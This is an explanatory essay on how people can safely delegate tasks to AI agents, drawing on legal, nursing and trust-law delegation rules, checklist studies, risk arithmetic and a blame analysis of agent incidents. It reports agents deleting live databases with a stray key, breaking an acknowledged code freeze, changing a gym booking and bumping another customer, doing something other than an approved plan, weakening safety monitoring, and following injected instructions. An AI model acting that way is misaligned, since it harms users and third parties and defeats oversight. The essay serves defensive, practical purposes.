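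These views lead to different checks. A lawyer gives an assistant instructions and reviews the work, asks a vendor about its security and confidentiality terms, and learns how a tool tends to fail. Someone using an agent at home needs some of each check, because an agent that sorts receipts perfectly may still come from a company that keeps every receipt.

The Oregon bar gives an example of an agent overreaching in a law office. A lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client, and the agent sends an engagement letter on its own. The recipient reasonably believes they now have a lawyer, but the lawyer may not know about the letter or want the case. The bar calls it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions.

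Alabama goes further and recommends a documented human review before an agent takes any action on a client's matter. The evidence on approval prompts casts doubt on that advice, since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A record that somebody clicked to approve an action doesn't prove they read anything. Lawyers may do better than the testers because they know the subject and could lose their licence, and a court filing needs far fewer approvals than an afternoon of shell commands. Alabama's other advice is easier to follow at handover. It recommends that lawyers write down what the agent may do on its own, ask the vendor what safeguards and activity logs the product has, and then audit those logs regularly.

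The Alabama guidance also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents proposed by Steven Cordero, a lawyer. One forbids an agent to hallucinate, meaning invent facts or sources, but no permission setting can enforce that. Another forbids access to nonpublic information unless the attorney directs it, which a lawyer can enforce by not giving the agent access to files that contain it. Cordero acknowledges that building such principles into an agent won't ensure that it follows them.

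California's guidance ties the amount of oversight to the agent's autonomy and access. The state's Supreme Court asked the bar in August 2025 to consider addressing agents, according to the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3*. The guidance does so at length, but the bar's proposed amendments to the binding rules never use the term "agentic AI", an omission that Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticizes. The bar chose to fold AI into lawyers' existing duties, which may be reasonable but leaves lawyers to work out how a rule about assistants applies to software.

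### Work the delegator has to keep

Nurses may not delegate anything that needs clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decision making. Alabama similarly tells lawyers never to delegate legal judgement, negotiation or strategy to AI.

A literal ban on delegating judgement would rule out most uses of an agent, since even tidying a Downloads folder means deciding what counts as clutter. Trust law had this problem for decades. Under the old rule, trustees could delegate "ministerial" tasks but not discretionary ones, a distinction the drafters of the 1994 Act called "frequently arbitrary".

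The 1959 Restatement said there was no clear line and listed factors to weigh instead, including how much discretion the task involved, how valuable the property was, whether it was principal or income, and whether the job needed professional skill the trustee lacked. These factors work quite well for an agent. Entering receipts from copies takes little discretion and puts nothing valuable at risk. Deciding which purchases to claim as business expenses takes more discretion, and a mistake could cost the user money or bring a letter from the tax authority. The agent can list the doubtful purchases for the user or the accountant to decide on.

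The distinction between a trust's principal and its income also applies roughly to work given to AI agents. A trust can usually recover from a year of poor income more easily than from losing its principal. Similarly, a user can have an agent redo a bad spreadsheet but can't replace the only scan of an old document if the agent deletes it.

California also bars lawyers from letting an AI system autonomously file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf. A user can apply a similar rule about specific actions without deciding whether a task involves judgement, by withholding the access the agent needs to send or submit anything. The agent can still draft the document.

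The nursing guidelines also bar an assistant from passing the task on to anyone else, a limit that matters more for agents than for people. Oregon warns that an agent with a broad goal can create other agents to handle parts of it without human input. Those agents may not receive the user's full brief. Before starting, a user can check whether the product lets agents create other agents, whether the same access limits apply to every agent, and whether the user can turn the feature off.

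A nurse who doesn't think a task is appropriate to delegate should do it themselves.

### Information that belongs to someone else

Lawyers have an extra reason to be careful about what an agent reads, because the secrets belong to their clients. Under Alabama's guidance, typing client information into an AI system may count as disclosing it to a third party. In California, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that may pose material risks to confidentiality or security.

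Protecting client information is harder with an agent than with a chatbot. A lawyer chooses what to paste into a chat window, but an agent with standing access to email, calendars and client files can read far more than the task requires. California warns that a poorly configured agent could disclose information from one client's matter in another's. Oregon tells lawyers to check not only the vendor but also the other companies whose software the vendor uses, since they may receive the data too.

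Ordinary users can take risks with their own information, but much of what they hold is about other people. An inbox may contain a friend's diagnosis or a tenant's bank details, and neither person has agreed to let an AI company process that information. Employees also need to know whether their employer allows company files in the product they want to use.

Alabama recommends replacing names with substitute identifiers. A therapist who wants an agent to total a year of invoices, for example, could replace each client's name with a number and keep the list matching numbers to names outside the agent's folder. An appointment date and a postcode may still be enough to identify someone, so it's better to remove those too if they aren't needed for the totals. Alabama also prefers business versions of AI products, whose contracts typically forbid the provider from training models on the customer's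 data. It warns that a court may order a lawyer to hand over prompts and activity logs.

### Do structured handovers and checklists work?

Professional rules record what experienced people think is wise, which doesn't prove that following them prevents mistakes. Hospitals have measured the effects of two related practices, surgical checklists and structured handoffs of responsibility for a patient from one doctor to another.

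*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) studied I-PASS, a format for handoffs between shifts. The doctor going off duty says how ill the patient is, sums up the case, lists what still has to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then restates what they heard. I-PASS ran in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada from 2011 to 2013, according to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* (2014).

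Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions.

Starmer and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the intervention, with no control group, so other changes over the period could explain some of the drop. Besides teaching a mnemonic, the hospitals trained the doctors, had senior staff observe handoffs and ran a campaign to keep the practice going, so the result doesn't show how much a written format would achieve alone.

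A later study in an orthopaedic department, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, was less encouraging. Of the staff who answered a survey, 70% thought that communication and patient safety had improved. But readmissions, infections and several other outcomes showed no statistically significant difference between about 1,000 patients before the change and a similar number afterwards. The programme could still have prevented mistakes, because those outcomes depend on much besides handoffs and many errors never lead to a readmission. Staff could also have overestimated the improvement.

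Studies of surgical checklists disagree more sharply. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports what happened when hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Before and after an operation, the team confirmed details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%.

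In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

Much of the difference may come from how the hospitals introduced the checklists. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a study, and local teams trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals were responding to a provincial policy that required them to report how often they used a checklist. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick "team confirmed the patient's identity" while the surgeon is still washing their hands.

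Half of the eight hospitals were in poorer countries, where a basic check might prevent more deaths, while Ontario's death rate was already low. Haynes and colleagues had staff follow patients and record complications, whereas Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which miss many complications. Checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the margin of error ran from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase. But a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals looks very unlikely there.

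Getting people to stick to a routine is hard, even when the routine works. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, a routine for handing off patients. The paper cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

For someone handing a job to an agent, a saved template for the brief might serve the same purpose as that form. The Ontario study is a reason to choose checks that produce something to look at. "Backup made" is easy to tick from memory, so a better check is to restore a file from the backup and open it.

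### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People who delegate to other people rely on them to catch some of their mistakes. A nursing assistant who hasn't practised a procedure for a year is supposed to say so. An AI agent may carry on regardless, and some leading models guess at about half or more of the factual questions they can't answer correctly. The person handing over the task therefore has to look for the limits of the agent's competence themselves.

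Asking the agent to restate the job, as the incoming doctor does in an I-PASS handoff, is still useful because it can reveal, for example, that the agent has confused the tax year with the calendar year. But a correct restatement is weaker evidence from an agent than from a colleague, because agents can describe a plan accurately, get approval for it and then do something else.

Rule 5.3 seems a natural fit for AI agents because it already covers delegates who have no licence. But an agent has no former employer to vouch for it, as a paralegal can have, and no money to pay for damage. A paralegal also has a job and a reputation to lose, whereas the threat of dismissal doesn't restrain an agent, so whoever delegates to one has to rely more on limiting its access. In a law firm, as the National Law Review puts it, "a human lawyer holds the license". At home, the user may be the only person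 whose savings or files are at stake. Whether the company behind the agent owes them anything depends on legal tests of fault and on the contract.

The lack of liability matters most to people who can't judge the work themselves. Nurses and lawyers usually delegate tasks they understand, so they can recognise a bad result, but trustees often hire a manager because the manager knows more than they do. Section 9 makes up for this with careful selection, written terms, periodic review and the manager's own legal duty to the trust. A person who asks an agent to prepare a tax return they don't understand is in the trustee's position, except that the agent owes them no legal duty. They could pay an accountant to check the return, which would restore some of that protection.

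Supervision also works differently with AI agents. A nurse can be "ready and available to intervene" because an assistant performs a procedure at human speed. If an agent's file deletion takes nine seconds, an available supervisor can't step in soon enough to stop it.

Nursing employers retest assistants periodically because people lose skills they seldom use. An agent's competence can change more suddenly, because a software update can replace the model behind it while its name and screen stay the same. California tells lawyers to reassess AI systems periodically, including when they use them for new kinds of legal work. A user can keep the 20 receipts from the original trial, note which model sorted them, and run the trial again after an update.

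Agents are easier to test than people. A hospital can't have an assistant repeat a procedure 60 times as a test, but a user can have an agent sort 60 batches of copied receipts and pay only the usage fees. The agent doesn't get tired or offended. If the model and settings stay the same, the agent in the trial is also much closer to the one that does the job than a candidate at an interview is to the employee who later starts work.

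Testing an agent takes more trials than people might expect. If an agent handles 30 varied batches without a mistake, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. After 60 varied batches without a mistake, that limit falls to about 5%. Running the same batch 60 times shows only that the agent is consistent on that batch, and it may be consistently missing refunds.

A user can also test an agent in ways that would insult a person, such as a new bookkeeper. For example, they can put a file of made-up passwords in the trial folder, give the agent an unrelated job, and check the activity log to see whether it opened the file.

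## How much checking is a given task worth?

Running 60 trial batches makes sense for a bookkeeper with thousands of receipts to enter, but not for someone with one shoebox of them. A check is worth making when the harm it prevents on average outweighs the time and money it takes. To estimate the harm prevented, multiply the reduction in the chance of harm by the size of the harm.

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying a folder that holds 200 hours of work, and a two-minute copy removes that risk. These figures are assumed, and nobody has measured them. One-thousandth of 200 hours is 12 minutes, so spending two minutes on the copy saves 12 minutes of work on average.

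A check that barely reduces the risk may not be worth even a few minutes. If the first copy works nine times in ten, the remaining risk is 1 in 10,000, and a second copy could save at most 1.2 minutes on average. Approval prompts can also take more time than they save. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A user who refused the same share would save about 1.6 of the 12 minutes, but answering fifty prompts, at an assumed five seconds each, would take over four minutes.

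Small risks add up when a user repeats a task. Over 500 runs, or about two every working day for a year, the chance of losing the folder at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, if the runs are independent. Copying the folder by hand every time would take nearly 17 hours in total, compared with an average loss of 100 hours without copies. A backup program that makes the copies automatically would save most of that time.

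### Unknown odds and other people's losses

Users don't know the probabilities and can't easily measure them. A user would need about 3,000 runs without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below 1 in 1,000.

It can help to calculate how high the risk must be to justify the time a check takes. Spending two minutes copying a folder that holds 200 hours of work is worthwhile if the risk of losing that work is above 1 in 6,000. Hardly anyone could be confident that an agent is safer than that, so the copy is clearly worth making. An hour of preparation to protect the same folder is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 in 200, which is much more debatable.

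The calculation can also leave out losses to other people. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed a case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse that. The assistant's user may have lost nothing, so a calculation that counted only the user's losses would have put the value of preventing this at zero. It should also count the other customer's lost place.

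Averages also describe rare, severe losses poorly. Out of 1,000 people who make the copy, 999 spend two minutes for no benefit and one saves five weeks of work. Losing five weeks of work just before a deadline can be far worse than 200 separate delays of an hour, so it's reasonable to spend more than 12 minutes preventing it, just as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back. For something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a family's photos, a firm rule is better than an average: the agent doesn't get access until there is a second copy.

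### Three levels of checking

Most users won't do this arithmetic before every task. It's easier to ask what the agent could change and whether the user could undo it, which gives three levels of checking.

| Level | What the agent can do | What to check first | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read chosen material, without changing it or sending it anywhere | Whether the material is suitable to share with the AI company, whether the access really is read-only, and how to verify the answer | About 10 minutes |
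| Reversible changes | Also change things the user can restore | The read-only checks, plus a tested copy, a small trial and a working stop control | About 20 minutes more |
| Irreversible or outward-facing actions | Send, pay, publish, delete permanently or affect other people | The checks for both lower levels, plus a separate look at each such action | A minute or so more per action |

These times are for a first run. A repeat of the same job might need only a fresh copy and a quick look at the settings, unless the agent or its access has changed.

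The level depends on everything the agent can do, which may be much more than the task requires. An agent that only has to summarise some emails belongs in the top level if it can also send them. So does one that can browse the web while reading private files. Removing access the task doesn't need can move the agent down a level and save time on checks.

Some products have settings that resemble these levels. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one that lets ChatGPT read from a connected app but requires it to ask before making changes. Another also lets it take "low-risk" actions without asking, but the user doesn't define which actions qualify. A third, available only for some apps, allows every supported action.

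Codex divides access differently. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, it has three built-in profiles: one lets commands only read, one lets them write inside the chosen work folders, and one lets them run without the sandbox's restrictions. Changes made under the second profile count as reversible only if the user has a copy of the folders.

### A worked example: cleaning up an inbox

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* suggests "Declutter your inbox" as a job for Spark, its personal AI agent. The job covers all three levels. Summarising newsletters requires only reading, archiving them is usually easy to reverse, and unsubscribing from email lists means contacting somebody else's system.

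Suppose an inbox contains 5,000 messages from 40 companies that send both adverts and things worth keeping, such as tickets and receipts. Archiving everything from an airline would hide next month's boarding pass along with the special offers, so someone has to look at each message. At two seconds per message, that would take nearly three hours by hand. The two-second figure is an assumption, as are the times in the table.

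| Stage | Check | Time | Don't delegate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Try a search or filter in the mail program | 1 minute | It does the job |
| Reading | Consider whose information is in the inbox | 2 minutes | It includes clients' or an employer's information that the user has no permission to share |
| Reading | Connect the right account, allow reading only, and turn off web access and other apps | 3 minutes | The agent could still send messages without asking |
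| Reading | Write a brief saying what counts as an advert | 3 minutes | The user can't describe what to keep |
| Reading | Compare the agent's message counts for three companies with the mail program's | 3 minutes | The counts are far apart |
| Archiving | Export the mailbox and open the copy | 7 minutes | The copy is incomplete or won't open |
| Archiving | Read the agent's list of companies and mark exceptions | 8 minutes | There are so many exceptions that sorting by hand is quicker |
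| Archiving | Find the stop control and the page for disconnecting the agent | 2 minutes | The user can't find a reliable way to stop it |
| Archiving | Have the agent label and archive 20 messages, then move them back | 5 minutes | A message is missing, or the agent archived something worth keeping |
| Unsubscribing | Check each company and what its link would do | 10 minutes | The user could unsubscribe in the same time |

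The reading stage takes 12 minutes to set up and produces a list of what the agent would archive. People can connect the wrong account by mistake, since many have a work account and a personal one open in the same browser. OpenAI tells people who let ChatGPT use their Chrome browser to review which account is active before ChatGPT continues.

Archiving requires permission to change messages, and on some mail services the same permission also covers sending messages or moving them to the trash. If the product can't block those actions or at least require approval for them, the user should have the agent list the messages but not archive them. The label used in the trial makes archiving easier to undo, because one search finds every message the agent moved. Handling one company per session, as with one month of receipts, also makes compaction less likely to remove an exception.

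The mailbox export is the hardest check to justify by arithmetic. If losing the mailbox would set the user back 100 hours, a seven-minute export saves time on average only if the risk of loss is above about 1 in 860. Nobody knows whether the risk is that high, but the copy would also help if the user got locked out of the account. If the user keeps it up to date, it can also serve as a backup for later clean-ups.

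Google warns that clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends Spark's web browsing, but the task may continue in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click the stop button in Spark's own text box. To undo a change in Gmail or another Google Workspace service, the user has to correct it in that service.

The user should do the unsubscribing, because 40 companies at 15 seconds each takes 10 minutes, and checking the agent's requests properly would take about as long. An unsubscribe page may also offer to stop every message from the company, including booking alerts. The agent doesn't need to delete anything permanently to tidy the inbox.

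Afterwards, the user can spend five minutes searching the labelled messages for words such as "ticket" and "invoice". Including 10 minutes of unsubscribing, the whole job takes 49 minutes of the user's attention, compared with about three hours by hand. For an inbox of 600 messages, sorting by hand would take only 20 minutes, so delegating it would waste time even if the agent made no mistakes.

### Where the published advice agrees

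On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The calculation above uses impact and likelihood, while reversibility separates the levels. The agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when that approval is needed.

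Agent makers make similar distinctions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* separates tools that read from tools that write, and recommends a dedicated folder and backups. It advises manual approval when the agent works with sensitive files or accounts, when it uses new tools or sites, and when a mistake would be hard to undo. OpenAI lists sending messages, deleting files and making purchases among the actions that may need extra review.

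The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations in August, after several incidents with AI agents. The advice likewise ties human involvement to the possible consequences of unexpected behaviour, and warns against relying on prompts without technical controls, according to DIGIT. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

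Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely*, written for the public, suggests starting with low-consequence tasks that are easy to verify and undo. This is probably the most useful advice for beginners, because they can follow it without knowing how agents work.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the publications were all independent. The NCSC helped write the joint guidance, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* closely follows Anthropic's list. The publications also offer little evidence of how much harm each measure prevents.

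### What the advice leaves to the user

The Australian Signals Directorate tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out using agents on most inboxes, which contain medical appointments, bank notices and password reset links. Google offers the inbox as an example task, but on the same page it tells users to be extra watchful when Spark uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail.

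OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" and recommends asking for specific things. Specific requests make it harder for planted text to redirect the agent, but the inbox is just as sensitive.

The Australian rule is the safer default for an email account that can reset the user's other passwords. A user who still wants help could forward only the newsletters to a second address and connect the agent to that. This takes time to set up, but a mistake then affects only copies of newsletters. For the mixed messages in the worked example, the user would first have to do the sorting meant for the agent, so a cautious user may have to leave some of the clutter.

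The joint guidance also recommends considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. Companies that sell agents have little reason to suggest dropping a task, but an untidy inbox, for example, may not need cleaning up if it has a good search function.

The advice differs on supervision too. Google calls active supervision the most important protection when using Spark, yet Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once and carry out scheduled tasks while the user is offline. Google warns that an offline user may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. Anthropic is more realistic about individual commands. It says users shouldn't expect to validate every one and asks them to watch instead for signs such as the agent opening files they didn't mention, which is easier than reading every command but still requires someone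 to watch.

Users also have to estimate the risk themselves. The six agencies tell organisations to assess likelihood but give no figures. Google and Anthropic say users are responsible for what the agent does, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* specifically includes unexpected purchases. A user who can't tell whether an unexpected purchase is likely can still prevent one by not giving the agent a way to pay.

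### Advice an ordinary user can't follow

The agencies wrote the joint guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and much of it takes a security team to carry out. A person tidying an inbox can't make an agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, or hire specialists to test it by attacking it first. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre names individuals with connected email, shopping and smart-home accounts among those at risk. But many of the technical controls it recommends, such as checking what an agent stores in its memory and monitoring for anomalies, depend on the product's maker.

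Some precautions are possible only if the product has the right setting. The Isle of Man centre recommends caps on tool calls, retries and spending, but a user can't cap retries in an app that doesn't offer this. The NCSC wants agents always to operate in a sandbox, which limits the damage to a computer but can't protect an email account that the user has connected to the agent.

Some other advice depends on users noticing things they can't see. Anthropic asks users to monitor Claude for signs of prompt injection, but also says Claude could act on planted instructions before they notice. Anthropic says users of Claude's browser extension should skip all approvals only when they completely trust every action, connector, file and app involved. Nobody can be that sure of a live inbox, because a stranger can send it a message at any time.

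## Which failures should the person delegating have seen coming?

Google and Anthropic tell users that they are responsible for what an agent does. That seems fair when someone gives an agent free access to the only copy of their family photos, but much less fair when the agent finds a power its user didn't know existed. Telling these cases apart requires working out what the user could have known when they handed over the task, without the benefit of hindsight. Courts and accident investigators have long faced this problem and have several tests for it.

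### Tests from law and accident investigation

In negligence cases, courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm, but usually not whether they would have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The House of Lords accepted that nobody would have expected an explosion, but held the Post Office liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.

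Whether a failure counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Almost anyone could have foreseen that an agent with access to files might delete some of them, but very few people would have foreseen that an agent working on a test system would find a key in an unrelated file and use it to delete live data.

Under the "open and obvious" doctrine in American product liability law, a company that makes kitchen knives doesn't have to warn people that knives cut, because they already know. New York's highest court once went further. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), a man who caught his hands in an onion-topping machine lost his case against the maker because anyone could see the danger. The court abandoned that rule in *Micallef v. Miehle Co.* (1976), where a printer hurt his hand while removing a speck from the plate of a running press. He knew the risk, but the maker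 still had a duty to design the press with reasonable care. An obvious danger can therefore count against the user without clearing the manufacturer.

Accident investigators often use the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) and credited to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who knows only what that person knew at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, Reason sees little point in blaming the individual. He also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made the same mistake.

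This test would excuse almost everyone who approves a dangerous command, since more than five in six of Anthropic's testers did so. But a common practice may still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats lost barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few other tugs carried working radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

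### Why accidents look obvious afterwards

All these tests require someone to judge, after an accident, how things looked before it. Baruch Fischhoff showed how hard that is in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Another group was told that the Gurkhas had won and gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among people who didn't know the result.

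The supposed result also changed which details in the passage people considered relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, or to guess what uninformed readers had said. They still gave the outcome too high a probability and seemed largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias in negligence judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. A second group learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias didn't reduce the effect.

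The reaction to the PocketOS deletion shows some signs of the same bias. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collected comments from people at security companies, two of whom called the deletion a "predictable outcome". Another, John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs, asked why PocketOS would put an agent in charge of a production database if not to save time and money. But nobody had put the agent in charge of one; it was doing a routine job in the test system when it found the key.

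The commentators had a point about the general danger, because Replit's agent had deleted a live database nine months earlier. The specific way it happened this time was much harder to predict. One way to correct for hindsight is to consider how often the same warning sign leads to nothing. Plenty of developers have an old key in a file and have never lost a database because of it, so the key was a weaker warning beforehand than it seems now.

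### Four conditions for an obvious failure

Combining these tests gives four conditions for calling the cause of a failure obvious at handover.

A user should have seen a failure coming only if its cause was already present when they handed over the task. If the agent creates the problem an hour into the job, the user couldn't have found it beforehand, even if the general risk was foreseeable. Evidence that came to light only after the accident doesn't count either.

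This particular user must have been able to see it, either directly or with an ordinary check such as searching a folder. This condition comes from the substitution test, in which we judge people by what they could know from their own position. A professional programmer and a retired teacher may see very different things in the same product's settings.

The person delegating should have foreseen a failure only if the danger was commonly known, as a knife's is. Seeing a file called "credentials" doesn't warn someone who doesn't know what an agent could do with it. Common knowledge changes over time, so the date of the accident matters.

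Finally, the check must have taken little effort compared with what was at stake. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand set out a formula for negligence much like the earlier calculation for copying a folder.

An accident may have several causes, and each should be judged separately. A cause is obvious if an ordinary careful user would have met all four conditions. It is obvious only to a specialist if seeing it or recognising the danger takes technical knowledge. If even a specialist would not have met all four, it isn't obvious. A cause must also be something a user could look for, such as permission to delete email. "The agent might misbehave" is true of every job, so counting it as a cause would make every failure obvious.

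### Sorting the incidents

The table applies the conditions to a dozen causes from five incidents and one unverified report, based on what people knew at the time. Some of these verdicts are debatable.

| Incident | Cause | Present at handover | Visible to this user | Commonly known | Cheap to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Permission to delete email when the job was only to suggest deletions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Obvious |
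| Yue's inbox | An inbox big enough to trigger compaction | Yes | Yes, from its size | To people who work with agents | Yes | Specialist |
| Davidov's photos | Irreplaceable photos within the agent's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Obvious |
| PocketOS | No recent backup outside Railway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Obvious |
| PocketOS | A key in a file the agent could read | Yes | Yes, by searching | To developers | Yes | Specialist |
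| PocketOS | The key's power to delete live data | Yes | No | No | Only for someone who suspected it | Not obvious |
| Replit | A freeze that was only an instruction | Yes | Partly, by testing it | To specialists | Yes | Specialist |
| Replit | One database for the test and live versions | Yes | Yes, by changing a test record | To developers | Yes | Specialist |
| DataTalks.Club | Two websites in one Terraform setup | Yes | Yes, the agent advised against it | To developers | Yes | Specialist |
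| DataTalks.Club | Backups that could disappear with the database | Yes | Yes, by checking how AWS handles them | To developers | Yes | Specialist |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent's replacement of the state file | No | No | No | No | Not obvious |
| 48,000 files (unverified) | Junctions that led to live files | Yes | Yes, with a command | To experienced Windows users | Yes | Specialist |

PocketOS shows why it helps to separate the causes of a failure. Its founder knew, or could easily have found out, that the company's newest backup outside Railway was months old. Even people who have never run a database are commonly advised to keep a second copy of important data somewhere else. The key's power to delete a volume was harder to foresee, because it was hidden even from the people who had created the key to manage web addresses.

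A suspicious developer could have tested the key by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it, but hardly anyone would think to do that with a web-address key. Another competent developer would probably have missed the danger too. The obvious failure was not keeping a recent backup elsewhere, and it made the hidden one worse. With a separate copy of the previous day's data, PocketOS could have recovered most of its bookings without knowing anything about the key.

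Yue's case is harder to judge. An agent that only has to suggest deletions doesn't need permission to make them, and an ordinary user can understand that without knowing what compaction is. But the check was easy only if OpenClaw could be connected to her email service without that permission. The agent had also behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, and many competent people would have trusted it by then. So a user can miss an obvious cause without deserving much blame.

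Whether someone should have foreseen a failure like Replit's depends on when it happened. In July 2025, few people outside the field knew that an agent might break a freeze it had acknowledged. Someone who relies on such an instruction today has had more than a year of widely reported accidents to learn from, so the failure is now much easier to foresee. Lemkin had more warning than most, because he had already lost a database before he tried a second freeze. A test wouldn't have shown whether the freeze would hold, because an agent that obeys a freeze once may break it an hour later.

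At DataTalks.Club, the agent had pointed out a safer setup, which Grigorev rejected to save a few dollars a month. Such a warning alerts a user to a cause of failure they might otherwise have missed, although only someone who knew Terraform could judge how serious the danger was. The state file was swapped later. Grigorev could perhaps have caught the swap by reading what the "destroy" command would remove, but that check would have happened during the run rather than before it.

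Baude, the law professor, isn't in the table because nobody has published an explanation of how updating page numbers led the agent to delete a year of notes. Giving the agent access to his original files was an obvious risk, but he lost nothing because Dropbox kept copies. With backups, users can be prepared well enough for an accident even if they can't predict its cause.

Seven of the twelve causes were obvious only to a specialist. This count is weak evidence about accidents in general, because most of the people involved worked in technology and their losses made the news. Yue, Grigorev and Crane had enough technical knowledge to find many of these causes. It would be much easier to excuse a home user who lost a folder through a Windows junction.

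Users would have trouble finding some causes of failure, such as gaps in the harness's filters on shell commands. Zhong and colleagues report that Claude Code's roughly 150 default rules aren't public. VS Code Copilot's 122 rules take up 5,600 lines of code, which few users will read. Other causes arise only when the agent writes a command, such as the badly formatted quotation marks that led one agent to wipe an entire drive.

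Some failures would have happened no matter what the user checked beforehand. For example, in cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### The dispute over blame

People who hold users responsible usually point to the access those users gave the agent. Ulveon (2026), in *Why did AI destroy my production database?*, answers the title's question: "Because you gave it credentials, reachability, and insufficient blast-radius controls." (The blast radius is how far damage from one mistake can spread.) Ulveon works in site reliability engineering, which aims to keep online services running, and wants companies to treat agents like employees who might be careless or malicious. If one mistaken command can destroy a business, the business has a design problem whether a person or an agent runs it.

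But Ulveon also defends "blameless" reviews, in which a company doesn't scold the employee who caused an outage. It restores the service, finds out why one person could do so much damage and fixes that. In this argument, the organisation that designed the system is responsible. The argument is much weaker against someone using an agent at home, who didn't design the laptop, the harness or the email service and has no engineering team to change them.

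The security executives whom Alger quotes disagree about PocketOS. Gallagher thinks the company took risks to save money, and Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace asks how much responsibility model providers bear, and says that many of the guardrails on the market are only suggestions to the model. Ori Abargil of Noma Security notes that agents often have broader permissions than their users realise. Their companies sell security products, so they all have an interest in concluding that the existing protection was inadequate.

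*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, makes the best-known argument against blaming the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control over an accident absorbs the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. An agent's report that it has finished a job can mislead its user in a similar way.

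A company can show a user many approval prompts, knowing that people approve nearly all of them, and later cite the user's clicks as consent. If the user has no realistic way to judge a command, the prompt shifts blame to them but gives them little control.

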